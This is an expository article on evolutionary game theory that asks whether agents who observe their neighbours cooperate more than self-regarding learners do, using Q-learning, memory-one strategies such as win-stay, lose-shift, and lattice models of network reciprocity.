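# Self-regarding and neighbour-aware decision rules in evolutionary games: does observing one's surroundings promote cooperation?

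## What separates a self-regarding rule from a neighbour-aware one?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members repeatedly play a game with one another and adjust their behaviour. Much of it concerns social dilemmas, in which each individual earns more by defecting (taking without giving) even though everyone would earn more if everyone cooperated. To simulate such a population, a modeller gives each member, or agent, a rule for choosing whether to cooperate or defect. A self-regarding rule uses only the agent's own last action and what the agent has learned from its own payoffs, whereas a neighbour-aware rule responds to what partners or neighbours did. "Self-regarding" here refers to the information the rule uses, not to selfish motives.

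Many recent models get their rules from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, observe that in most such studies of group cooperation, agents decide only from their own past actions. They object that real people watch their surroundings and respond to their neighbours. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*.

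One argument for letting agents see more is realism, and another is that it should help. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, appeal to a general belief that agents with more information about their surroundings make better decisions and earn more. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more specific mechanism, in which cooperators who know nothing of their surroundings cannot form clusters, so defectors eliminate them.

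The first of these arguments has a gap, because better decisions for an agent that seeks its own payoff need not be cooperative. In a single round of a social dilemma, the better decision is to defect. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) treat the question as open and cite older work on imitating agents in which large neighbourhoods destroyed cooperation.

### Two games and a lattice

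In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R = 1 (the reward). If both defect, each gets P = 0 (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T = 1 + b (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S = −b (the sucker's payoff), where b > 0 is the dilemma strength.

Take b = 0.2. Against a cooperator, defecting brings 1.2 instead of 1. Against a defector it brings 0 instead of −0.2. So defecting gains exactly b whatever the partner does, and it costs the partner 1 + b. Put the other way round, a cooperator pays 0.2 to give somebody else 1.2, which is a benefit-to-cost ratio of (1 + b)/b = 6. At b = 0.5 the ratio is down to 3. (Not every paper uses these payoffs. Mangold and colleagues use a "weak" dilemma with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T between 1 and 2, where cooperating with a defector costs nothing, so their numbers do not line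 up directly with the others.)

The public goods game extends the conflict to a group of n players. Each player i either puts 1 into a common pool (a = 1) or puts in nothing (a = 0). The pool then grows by the synergy factor r, and all n players split it equally, free-riders included:

$$\Pi_i = \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j - a_i$$

With n = 5 and r = 3, the reduced synergy factor r/n is 0.6. If everybody contributes, each player nets 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2. If one player stops contributing, everybody's share falls to 2.4. The free-rider keeps all of it, while the four contributors net 1.4 each. If nobody contributes, everybody gets 0. A contributor recovers 0.6 of the unit it puts in and loses the other 0.4. This kind of dilemma arises whenever r lies between 1 and n.

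Modellers often put both games on a square lattice, a grid of L × L sites, usually with one agent on each. The edges wrap around so that no site is on a border. An agent's neighbours are the four agents above, below, left and right of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent takes the same action against all four. The model in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), for example, adds up the four payoffs, whereas Ku and colleagues average them because they vary the number of neighbours. At b = 0.2, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour collects 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 in total, or 0.7 on average. A defector on the same site would collect 3.6, or 0.9 on average.

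In the public goods game, an agent and its four neighbours form a group of five. Each agent is therefore the centre of one group and a member of four more, and papers differ over which of these five games count towards its payoff. *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2024) averages over all five, while Zheng and colleagues count only the game the agent initiates. This choice affects how much information an agent's payoff contains about its neighbours.

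### Q-learning, one round at a time

Q-learning is the algorithm behind most of the models at issue. Each agent keeps a table. The rows are states, meaning the situations the agent can tell apart, and the columns are the actions, cooperate (C) and defect (D). An entry Q(s, a) is a running estimate of the reward, present and future, that follows from taking action a in state s. A round then goes like this:

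1. The agent looks up the row for its current state s.
2. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the higher entry in that row. With probability ε it explores, choosing at random. This is the ε-greedy rule.
3. It plays the game and receives a payoff π.
4. The round just played puts it in a new state s′.
5. It revises the single entry it used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

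The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Zheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and several of the lattice models reuse those settings. At γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the entry for cooperating rises towards 10 if mutual cooperation lasts.

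For example, suppose b = 0.2 and an agent that cooperated last round has entries of 5.00 for cooperating again and 4.95 for defecting. It cooperates. If its partner also cooperates, the entry of 5.00 becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 5) = 5.05. If the partner defects, it becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−0.2 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.93.

The exploration rate ε can mean different things in different papers, so its values are not always directly comparable. Usually an exploring agent picks either action with equal probability, so it departs from the higher-valued action in its table only half the time it explores. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023), an exploring agent always takes the lower-valued action, so the same ε produces twice as many departures.

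### Four kinds of state

All of that machinery can stay as it is while the meaning of the rows changes. For an agent playing one partner, there are four standard choices. Suppose the agent has just cooperated and its partner has just defected:

| State | Rows in the table | Row the agent looks up next | Fixed rules the table can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-action | "I cooperated"; "I defected" | "I cooperated" | 4 |
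| Partner-action | "Partner cooperated"; "partner defected" | "Partner defected" | 4 |
| Joint | One for each of the four pairs of actions | "I cooperated, partner defected" | 16 |
| None (stateless) | A single row | The single row | 2 |

The last column counts the ways of assigning a preferred action to each row. An agent whose state is its own last action can follow four rules: always cooperate, always defect, repeat its last action or alternate. An agent whose state is its partner's last action can also follow the two unconditional rules, but its other two are tit-for-tat (do what the partner just did) and the opposite of tit-for-tat. The joint state allows all of these rules, along with others that depend on both players' actions, such as win-stay, lose-shift, which in this game means cooperating if both players did the same thing last round and defecting otherwise. A stateless learner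 has one value for cooperating and one for defecting, and plays the action with the higher value.

Zheng and colleagues use the first two rows of the table to build an unusually clean comparison of learners in pairs. Their agents have the same two-by-two table and the same learning parameters throughout, and the only thing that differs is whether the rows record the agent's own last action or its opponent's. Bertrand and colleagues give their agents the joint state. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study the stateless learner, whose update is the formula above with every s struck out:

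$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)\right]$$

On a lattice the own-action table still has two rows, but a neighbour-aware table that records what each of four neighbours did has 16, or 32 if it also includes the agent's own action. Modellers therefore summarise the neighbours' actions to keep the table small. Ku and colleagues record only how many neighbours cooperated, which gives five rows for four neighbours. Zheng and colleagues, in their public goods model, use three rows: more cooperators than defectors among the neighbours, equally many, or fewer. Li and colleagues combine the number of other contributors in the group (0 to 4) with the agent's own last action, which gives ten rows.

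Compression matters because an agent revises one entry per round. Ten rows hold twenty entries and two rows hold four, so the agent with ten rows revises each entry a fifth as often on average. The two agents therefore differ in how thoroughly they learn as well as in what they see. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues describes the same trade-off, in which an agent may never find a good strategy if the state includes too little, but learning becomes slow and complex if it includes too much.

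### Observing, caring and copying

"Other-regarding" can refer to what an agent observes, whose payoff it cares about, or whom it copies. Li and colleagues use the term in the first sense. Their other-regarding agents look at what their co-players did last time, and then maximise only their own payoff.

The models of other-regarding preference are about caring. In Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, players on a square lattice maximise a weighted sum of incomes: a weight 1 − w on their own and w on their co-players'. (The paper writes the weight as Q, which has nothing to do with Q-values.) The effect is to change the game. A player who defects on a cooperator now values the outcome at (1 − w)T + wS, and one who cooperates with a defector values it at (1 − w)S + wT. Put in the payoffs used above and a little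 algebra shows that cooperating becomes the better choice, whatever the partner does, as soon as

$$w > \frac{b}{1+2b}$$

At b = 0.2, the threshold is 1/7 of the total weight. A player who gives a partner's income exactly that much weight is indifferent between the two actions, and one who gives it more no longer faces a dilemma. Szabó and Szolnoki call a population in which everybody defects the "tragedy of the commons". Their simulations never end in this state when players are "fraternal" (w = 1/2), but when players are selfish (w = 0), the prisoner's dilemma always does if noise is low.

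A player in this model decides whether to switch actions by comparing what each would earn against its neighbours' current actions, and this holds at every value of w, including zero. The selfish players therefore take full account of their surroundings but still defect. Although they consider only the next payoff and not how a neighbour might respond later, their behaviour shows that information about neighbours does not by itself promote cooperation in this model. The cooperation comes entirely from the preference.

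Copying is different again. An imitating agent compares its payoff with a neighbour's and adopts the neighbour's behaviour with a probability that rises with the difference, so it needs to know what the neighbour did and also what the neighbour earned. Wang and Szolnoki combine copying with caring in a way that lets one tell them apart. Every agent in their public goods game copies, with probability

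$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-(\pi' - \pi)/\kappa]}$$

where π′ is the neighbour's payoff, π the agent's own, and κ = 0.1 a noise level. With equal payoffs the agent copies half the time, and with a neighbour who is 0.2 better off it copies 88% of the time. Self-regarding agents, in this paper's sense, put plain payoffs into the formula. Other-regarding agents put in a mixture, with a weight u on the average payoff of the surrounding agents. At u = 0 the two types are identical, and as u rises, cooperation takes over at lower synergy factors. Since both types copy in the same way, the gain comes from caring.

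Mangold and colleagues combine copying with learning. Their agents' state is always their own last action, but in some runs the available actions include "copy the best-earning neighbour". Information about the surroundings then enters through the agent's actions rather than its state. They also remark that "self-regarding" Q-learning is a new name for what computer scientists call independent Q-learning, where each agent updates its own table from its own reward. The two terms do not seem equivalent, because the agents of Ku and colleagues are independent learners in this sense but observe their neighbours every round.

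A test of whether observing one's surroundings promotes cooperation should change only what agents observe, with each agent still pursuing its own payoff and learning in the same way. Some of the evidence put forward for neighbour-aware learning does not meet that standard. Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both find more cooperation than in older models, but the older models they simulate alongside their own contain imitators, so the comparison changes the learning rule as well as the information.

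### What a payoff reveals about the neighbours

A self-regarding agent gets information about its neighbours through its payoff, which depends on what they do. In a pair, the payoff reveals what the partner did. At b = 0.2, a cooperator who receives 1 has met a cooperator, and one who receives −0.2 has met a defector. On the lattice, a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours collects m(1 + b) − 4b in total. If that comes to 1.6 at b = 0.2, two of the four cooperated. The agent cannot tell which two, but neither can an agent whose state is the number of cooperating neighbours. The inference fails when the payoff combines several public goods games. An agent that collects from all five of its groups gets a total that depends on twelve other agents, eight of whom are not its neighbours.

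In experiments with people, participants' earnings can also reveal information about what others did. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tried to separate information about one's own earnings from information about other people's decisions, using 616 participants in groups of four. Each participant had 20 units per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. A participant who contributes 10 and ends the round with 30 can work out that the group contributed 50 in total. Participants who see their earnings can therefore calculate the group's average contribution even when it is hidden, but not each other member's contribution.

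In a "black box" experiment, participants do not know that other people are involved. They put virtual coins into a box with uncertain returns, but they are actually playing a public goods game with each other (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*). They can still influence one another's learning. Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, found that people with this little information learn from their payoffs, and that they search differently depending on whether their payoff has just risen, fallen or stayed the same.

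A self-regarding Q-learner can react to its partner without deducing anything from its payoffs, because the payoffs change its values. The agent in the worked example values cooperating at 5.00 and defecting at 4.95. If its partner cooperates, the value of cooperating rises to 5.05 and the agent cooperates again, but if its partner defects, that value falls to 4.93 and the agent defects next time. For that one round it behaves just like an agent playing tit-for-tat, without having observed anybody. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) points out that even for a stateless learner, the whole history of play affects the next action through the values.

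This reaction is unreliable, though. If the entry for defecting had been 4.50, the agent's preference would have changed only on the partner's eighth defection in a row. An agent with a partner-action state can hold "defect after a defection" as a standing policy and act on it immediately, without changing its table. Bertrand and colleagues see this as the real limitation of learners without memory of past play, because such learners may end up cooperating but cannot learn to retaliate, so nothing deters a partner from exploiting them.

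*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) calls a learning rule "completely uncoupled" if a player's strategy depends only on that player's own past actions and realised payoffs. Every self-regarding rule fits this description. Completely uncoupled rules can sustain full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examine an earlier algorithm that does so.

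Each player in that algorithm is either content or discontent, and remembers a baseline action and a baseline payoff. A content player repeats its baseline action, apart from very rare experiments. If its payoff departs from the baseline, as happens when the partner switches, it will probably become discontent. A discontent player acts at random, and after each round becomes content again with probability δ^(1 − u), where u is the payoff it just received, on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is a small number. In Shah and Marden's example, mutual cooperation pays 0.5 each, mutual defection pays 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while its victim gets 0. With δ = 0.1, the probability that two discontent players both become content is 0.1 if they happen to cooperate, 0.063 if only one defects, and 0.025 if both defect. Multiplying the two players' probabilities adds their exponents, so the result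 depends on the sum of their payoffs. As δ shrinks, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, which here is mutual cooperation, even though neither ever sees what the other does.

This works only if every player follows the algorithm. If one player cooperates unconditionally, the other ends up defecting, because it earns a payoff of 0.8 by defecting and only 0.5 by cooperating. Shah and Marden prove that if even one player sticks to a fixed action or acts at random, no completely uncoupled algorithm can guarantee the best total across the broad class of games they consider. Observation may not help with an unconditional cooperator, since an agent that wants only its own payoff, and can see that its partner will always cooperate, still has reason to defect.

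## Why should seeing a partner's actions matter in a repeated dilemma?

A player who acts the same way whatever the partner does, such as an unconditional cooperator, gives the partner no reason to cooperate. If the game goes on for many rounds, a player who sees the partner's actions can cooperate only when the partner does, so that defecting now lowers the partner's later payoffs. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, implies that players who care only about their own payoffs can sustain cooperation in an endlessly repeated game. For players who remember only one round, it is known fairly exactly how much each has to see.

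### Four numbers for a rule

A memory-one strategy is a rule that uses only the last round. That round had one of four outcomes, so four probabilities describe the rule completely:

$$(p_{CC},\; p_{CD},\; p_{DC},\; p_{DD})$$

Each is the probability that the player cooperates now. The first subscript is the player's own last action and the second is the partner's, so $p_{CD}$ applies when the player cooperated and the partner defected.

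A rule is own-action-only if the partner's action makes no difference, so $p_{CC} = p_{CD}$ and $p_{DC} = p_{DD}$. It is partner-action-only if the player's own action makes no difference, so $p_{CC} = p_{DC}$ and $p_{CD} = p_{DD}$. Much of the literature, including *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, calls partner-action-only rules "reactive".

If all four probabilities are 0 or 1, the rule is deterministic. A joint-state table can hold 16 such rules. Six of them need at most one player's action: always cooperate (1, 1, 1, 1), always defect (0, 0, 0, 0), repeat (1, 1, 0, 0), alternate (0, 0, 1, 1), tit-for-tat (1, 0, 1, 0) and its opposite (0, 1, 0, 1). The other ten need both players' actions. They include "win-stay, lose-shift" (1, 0, 0, 1) and "grim" (1, 0, 0, 0). A grim player cooperates only if both players cooperated last time, so once either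 player defects, the grim player defects in every later round.

### If the partner does not react

Suppose the partner follows an own-action-only rule. The player's best reply then follows in four steps:

1. The partner's next action depends on the partner's own last action, which depended on the one before it, and so on back to the first round. Nothing the player does changes any of them.
2. In every round, defecting brings b more than cooperating, whatever the partner does.
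3. So if the player switches from cooperating to defecting in one round, it gains b in that round and loses nothing in any other.
4. The same switch pays in every round in which the player would have cooperated. The best reply is to defect always.

Two rules form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only its own rule. If both rules are own-action-only, each player's best reply is constant defection, so no equilibrium between them contains any cooperation. For example, two players who start by cooperating and then repeat their last action each earn 1 per round forever, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. But at b = 0.2, either could earn 1.2 per round by always defecting, which is worth 12.

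Seeing a partner's actions does not help if only one player reacts to them. A tit-for-tat player and a player who always repeats its own last move will also cooperate forever if both start by cooperating. The repeating player has no reason to defect, because its partner would punish it, but the tit-for-tat player can defect without being punished.

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove that a player whose partner uses a partner-action-only rule can always find a best reply among own-action-only rules. If the partner looks only at the player's last n actions, the player needs to look only at those same n actions, because the rest of the history does not affect what the partner does next. Seeing the partner's moves therefore does not improve the player's own reply. Observation matters here because it changes what is best for the player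 being observed, who now has something to lose by defecting.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Tit-for-tat is the obvious candidate for a rule that gives a partner something to lose. Since a cooperator pays b to give its partner 1 + b, defecting against a tit-for-tat player saves b now and forfeits 1 + b in the next round, which is worth γ(1 + b) today. Cooperating is the better choice if

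$$\gamma > \frac{b}{1+b}$$

At b = 0.2 the threshold is 1/6. At γ = 0.9, a player who defects saves 0.2 but loses 1.08, and so ends up worse off.

The trouble is that the calculation comes out the same after every history, including histories after which tit-for-tat requires the player to defect. Suppose players A and B both use tit-for-tat and have been cooperating, and A defects by mistake. In the next round A copies B's cooperation while B copies A's defection. Then they swap, and they go on swapping. B could do better by breaking the pattern, as these values for b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 show, counting from the round after the mistake:

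| What B does | B's payoffs, round by round | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Forgives and keeps cooperating | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
| Retaliates once, then cooperates | 1.2, −0.2, 1, 1, … | 9.12 |
| Keeps to tit-for-tat | 1.2, −0.2, 1.2, −0.2, … | 5.37 |

So B should forgive. But a player who always forgives is an unconditional cooperator, and A's best reply to that is to always defect. If γ is below the threshold, B should retaliate, but then it should also have defected from the start. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) finds that tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only if T + S = R + P and γ = (T − R)/(R − S). These payoffs meet the first condition, and the second becomes γ = b/(1 + b). At that single value, B is indifferent between forgiving and retaliating.

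Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculate how much cooperation mistakes destroy under each of the 16 deterministic rules, in a game without discounting in which players very occasionally do the opposite of what they intend. Two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, so they cooperate half the time and earn 0.5 per round on average, when they could have earned nearly 1. Making mistakes rarer does not help, because only another mistake can end a run of alternating defections, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation.

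Two players who just repeat their own last action also spend a quarter of their time in each outcome. On this measure, looking only at the partner produces no more cooperation than looking only at oneself.

There are two ways to rescue partner-action-only rules. One is to rule out mistakes. Glynatsi and colleagues describe a rule as a "partner" if its users are never the first to defect and if full cooperation between them is a Nash equilibrium. In a game without discounting, a rule that looks at the partner's last action qualifies if it prescribes certain cooperation after cooperation, and cooperation after a defection with probability at most 1 minus the ratio of cost to benefit. At b = 0.2 that limit is 5/6. Tit-for-tat, with a probability of 0, passes easily. Since nobody ever defects, nobody has to carry out the retaliation, and it makes no difference that carrying it out would be unprofitable.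 (With two rounds of memory, the limit is 5/6 after two defections and, on average over the two possible orders, 11/12 after one.)

The other way is to forgive at random. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability after its partner defects. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, set this probability at the limit, which is 5/6 in the example. With discounting at γ = 0.9, it has to be slightly lower, about 0.81. The partner then saves b by defecting and expects to lose exactly b in the next round, so every reply earns the same. This equilibrium survives mistakes, but it is weak because the partner has no reason to prefer following the rule to defecting.

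### What the second action adds

Win-stay, lose-shift deals with a mistake differently. Suppose again that A defects by accident. A earns 1.2, a good payoff, so it defects again. B earns −0.2, so it switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

The same sequence deters deliberate defection. A player who defects on a cooperating partner gains b at once and, in the next round, gets 0 in place of 1. After that everything is as before. The defection does not pay as long as

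$$\gamma \ge b$$

At b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, defecting once and then returning to the rule yields 1.2 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.3, compared with 10 for cooperating throughout.

Tit-for-tat also passed this test but failed when it had to retaliate. After a one-sided defection, a player whose partner uses win-stay, lose-shift knows that the partner will defect next. If the player also defects, as the rule requires, it earns 0 now and cooperation resumes in the next round, for a total value of 9. If it cooperates, it earns −0.2 and delays the recovery by a round, for a total value of 7.9. After mutual defection, the partner will cooperate next, so cooperating is again worth 10 and defecting 9.3. The rule is therefore the best reply to itself after all four outcomes.

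A rule that responds only to the partner's action cannot reproduce win-stay, lose-shift. When its partner defects, a win-stay, lose-shift player defects in punishment if it had cooperated, but switches to cooperation if both had defected. To tell these cases apart, the player must remember its own action.

(It does not strictly need to *watch* the partner, since in a pair its own payoff gives the partner's action away. An agent with an own-action state still cannot follow it as a fixed rule, because its table has no row for the payoff.)

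Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, ran evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection on mixed populations of probabilistic strategies. Tit-for-tat had been the standard model of reciprocity since Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well. Nowak and Sigmund attribute this to its users' ability to correct occasional mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators. This exploitation protects cooperation. With b = 0.2 and rare mistakes, an unconditional cooperator earns close to 1 per round against tit-for-tat players, who earn only 0.5 against each other. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread, and defectors then spread by exploiting them. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player, an unconditional cooperator earns only about 0.4, because after a mistake the other player earns more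 by defecting and keeps doing so until the next mistake.

### The equilibria among the sixteen rules

Usui and Ueda check whether each deterministic memory-one rule is a symmetric equilibrium, meaning that it is the best reply to itself whatever happened in the last round. In their model, the two players take turns learning the best reply to the other's fixed rule. Apart from rules that qualify only at a single value of γ, three are symmetric equilibria: always defect, grim, and win-stay, lose-shift. The table lists the conditions for each in terms of b, next to the cooperation levels that follow from Kim and colleagues' calculations for pairs who use the same rule.

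| Rule | Probabilities | Best reply to itself if | Cooperation level with rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | always | near 0 |
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | never | near 1 |
| Repeat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | never | 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | γ = b/(1 + b) exactly | 1/2 |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | γ > b/(1 + b) | near 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | γ > b | near 1 |

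Of the two rules that can support cooperation, grim has the easier condition to meet, because a defector loses all future cooperation, not just one round. At b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, defecting on a grim player earns 1.2 in total, while cooperating earns 10. But the first mistake ends the cooperation. Kim and colleagues also find that, with rare mistakes and no discounting, grim is an equilibrium only if the cost of cooperating exceeds a third of the benefit (b > 0.5). Below that, a player facing a grim partner does better by cooperating unconditionally and waiting for the partner to cooperate by accident. Win-stay, lose-shift remains an equilibrium in their model up to b = 1.

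*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) gives three examples of equilibrium rules for players who remember two rounds, including variants of grim and win-stay, lose-shift. It also proves that two-round equilibria remain equilibria when players can remember more rounds.

Evolution in a finite population leads to a similar ranking. Baek and colleagues simulated a process in which higher-earning individuals had more offspring, new rules appeared rarely, and players occasionally made mistakes. With only the four deterministic partner-action-only rules available, the population cycled: tit-for-tat players replaced defectors, unconditional cooperators replaced tit-for-tat players, and defectors returned. In a population of 100, always defect was in use 61.9% of the time. With all 16 memory-one rules available and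 a low cost of cooperating, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common rule, at 26.0%, and always defect fell to 10.9%. At a higher cost, always defect rose to 26.6% and win-stay, lose-shift fell to 7.8%. Allowing players to randomise helped cooperation among partner-action-only rules when the cost was low, because it made generous tit-for-tat possible.

All of these models assume that players, or selection, respond to the rules that others actually use, but players see only actions. Kim and colleagues consider a newcomer who watches a population, infers its rule and adopts the best reply. Pairs who use always defect, grim or the reverse of win-stay, lose-shift, (0, 1, 1, 0), all defect nearly all the time, so a newcomer can distinguish these rules only by how players react to rare mistakes. A newcomer who has seen too few mistakes to do so, and thinks the three rules equally likely, expects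 to earn most with win-stay, lose-shift if b is below about 0.94. A newcomer who had watched for long enough to recognise always defect would defect. In this model, therefore, poorer observation gives a defecting population a way out of defection.

### The prediction, and why learners may not follow it

For deterministic memory-one rules, then, theory predicts that cooperation in equilibrium requires each player's rule to respond to the other's actions. Once players make mistakes, each rule must also respond to the player's own last action, except at one exact value of γ. Even two players who see everything may defect, because always defecting is an equilibrium at every b and γ, including b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, where grim and win-stay, lose-shift are also equilibria.

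Learners need not reach any of these equilibria. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed grim player with R = 4, S = 0, T = 6, P = 1 and γ = 0.2, where the best reply is to always defect. The learner ended up playing grim instead. In each run it could defect against a still-cooperating partner only once, so it updated its estimate of that move's value only once, and the estimate stayed far too low. When the grim player made mistakes 1% of the time, cooperation occasionally restarted, and the learner learned to always defect.

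When two learners play each other, each also faces a partner whose rule keeps changing. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, start from the same three equilibria and study pairs of learners that see both actions and never stop exploring. These learners keep moving from one pair of rules to another, so the useful measure is the share of time they spend on cooperative pairs. Self-regarding learners can also cooperate outside equilibrium. The four-step argument against them assumes that the partner's rule stays fixed, but a Q-learner's rule can change whenever its payoffs do.

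## Does copying successful neighbours produce more cooperation than judging one's own payoff?

In most evolutionary models, an agent has no table of values and no memory of past rounds. It cooperates or defects, and occasionally revises that choice. In some models, agents revise by copying a neighbour who earned more. In others, each agent checks whether its own payoff is good enough and tends to switch if it is not. This is an earlier version of the contrast between neighbour-aware and self-regarding learners, though not an exact one, because copying success also requires knowing neighbours' payoffs.

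In a well-mixed population, which has no network, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Defectors therefore meet as many cooperators as cooperators do and earn b more per game, so agents who copy higher earners copy defectors, and cooperation dies out.

### How clusters of cooperators survive

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put such agents on a square lattice. The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* reproduces their model. Each agent plays a weak prisoner's dilemma (R = 1, S = P = 0, T = 1.85) with its eight neighbours and with itself, and sums the payoffs. All agents then simultaneously adopt the action of the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. From most starting points, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318, whereas in a well-mixed population it would fall to zero.

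The payoffs at the edge of a cluster explain why. On a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, a cooperator plays six cooperators, counting itself, and earns 6. The defector facing it plays three cooperators and earns 3 × 1.85 = 5.55, so it copies the cooperator and the cluster grows. But a defector in a notch in the cluster, with five cooperators around it, earns 9.25. That is more than the 9 a cooperator earns deep inside the cluster, so the cooperators next to the notch become defectors. When T is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators gain ground along straight edges but lose it along ragged ones.

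This is network reciprocity: cooperators survive because they mostly meet one another. No agent rewards or punishes anybody.

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, made copying less reliable. A randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour, then decides whether to copy that neighbour using the Fermi rule, the formula that Wang and Szolnoki later used in their public goods game. At a noise level of κ = 0.5, with four neighbours plus self-play, cooperators took over the whole lattice when T was below about 1.27 and died out when it was above about 1.66. In between, the two types coexisted. With less noise (κ = 0.1), cooperators survived until T reached about 1.85. With eight neighbours, however, they died out before T reached 1.4 at all three noise levels tried, so the coexistence that Nowak and May found at T = 1.85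 does not occur under this rule.

The takeover at low T is surprising, because a lone defector among cooperators earns more than anyone else. With four neighbours plus self-play, it earns 4T while each cooperator beside it earns 4. Eventually one of those cooperators copies it. The two adjacent defectors then have only three cooperating neighbours each and earn 3T, while the cooperators around them still earn 4. If T is below 4/3, the defectors now earn less than those cooperators, and one of them soon switches back. Szabó and Tőke compare this to the retaliation of a tit-for-tat player, although no player here retaliates. The defector's payoff falls because its success leads neighbours to copy it.

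All these figures come from the weak dilemma, in which cooperating with a defector earns the same as defecting against one. Clusters of cooperators survive less easily when cooperating earns less. EvoLudo, a collection of online tutorials, gives T < S + 5/3 as the rough limit for their survival when agents copy without error. With T = 1 + b and S = −b, that becomes b < 1/3, and noise tends to lower the limit.

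### The benefit-to-cost rule

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived a limit of this kind mathematically. Their main model uses "death-birth" updating. At each step a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site with a copy of themselves, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. (The cultural reading is that an agent drops its action and takes over a neighbour's, with a preference for high earners.) If every agent has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds k:

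$$\frac{1+b}{b} > k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad b < \frac{1}{k-1}$$

For four neighbours the bound is b < 1/3, and for eight it is b < 1/7. Fewer neighbours make cooperation easier.

The rule follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same empty site. Copies appear next to the agents they came from, so agents of the same type tend to be neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has. That extra neighbour is worth 1 + b, but the cooperator gives up b for each of its k neighbours, so it does better than the defector if 1 + b > kb.

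Selection "favours" cooperation here if, in a population of N agents, a single cooperator among defectors has more than a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, and a single defector among cooperators has less than a 1/N chance. Either would have a chance of exactly 1/N if payoffs made no difference. With 100 agents, a cooperator with a 1.1% chance meets the first condition, even though it fails 98.9% of the time. The rule therefore does not predict a level of cooperation.

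The derivation also assumes weak selection, meaning that the game contributes only slightly to an agent's fitness, and a population much larger than k. It tracks only pairs of neighbours, an approximation suited to networks without loops. Lattices have many loops, but simulations with 100 and 500 agents still agreed well with the rule on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks (in which a few agents, the hubs, have very many neighbours). In these simulations a ratio above k was necessary for cooperation but not always sufficient. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) later extended this kind of result to networks with links of unequal strength by replacing k with an "effective degree", a measure of how many neighbours an agent effectively has.

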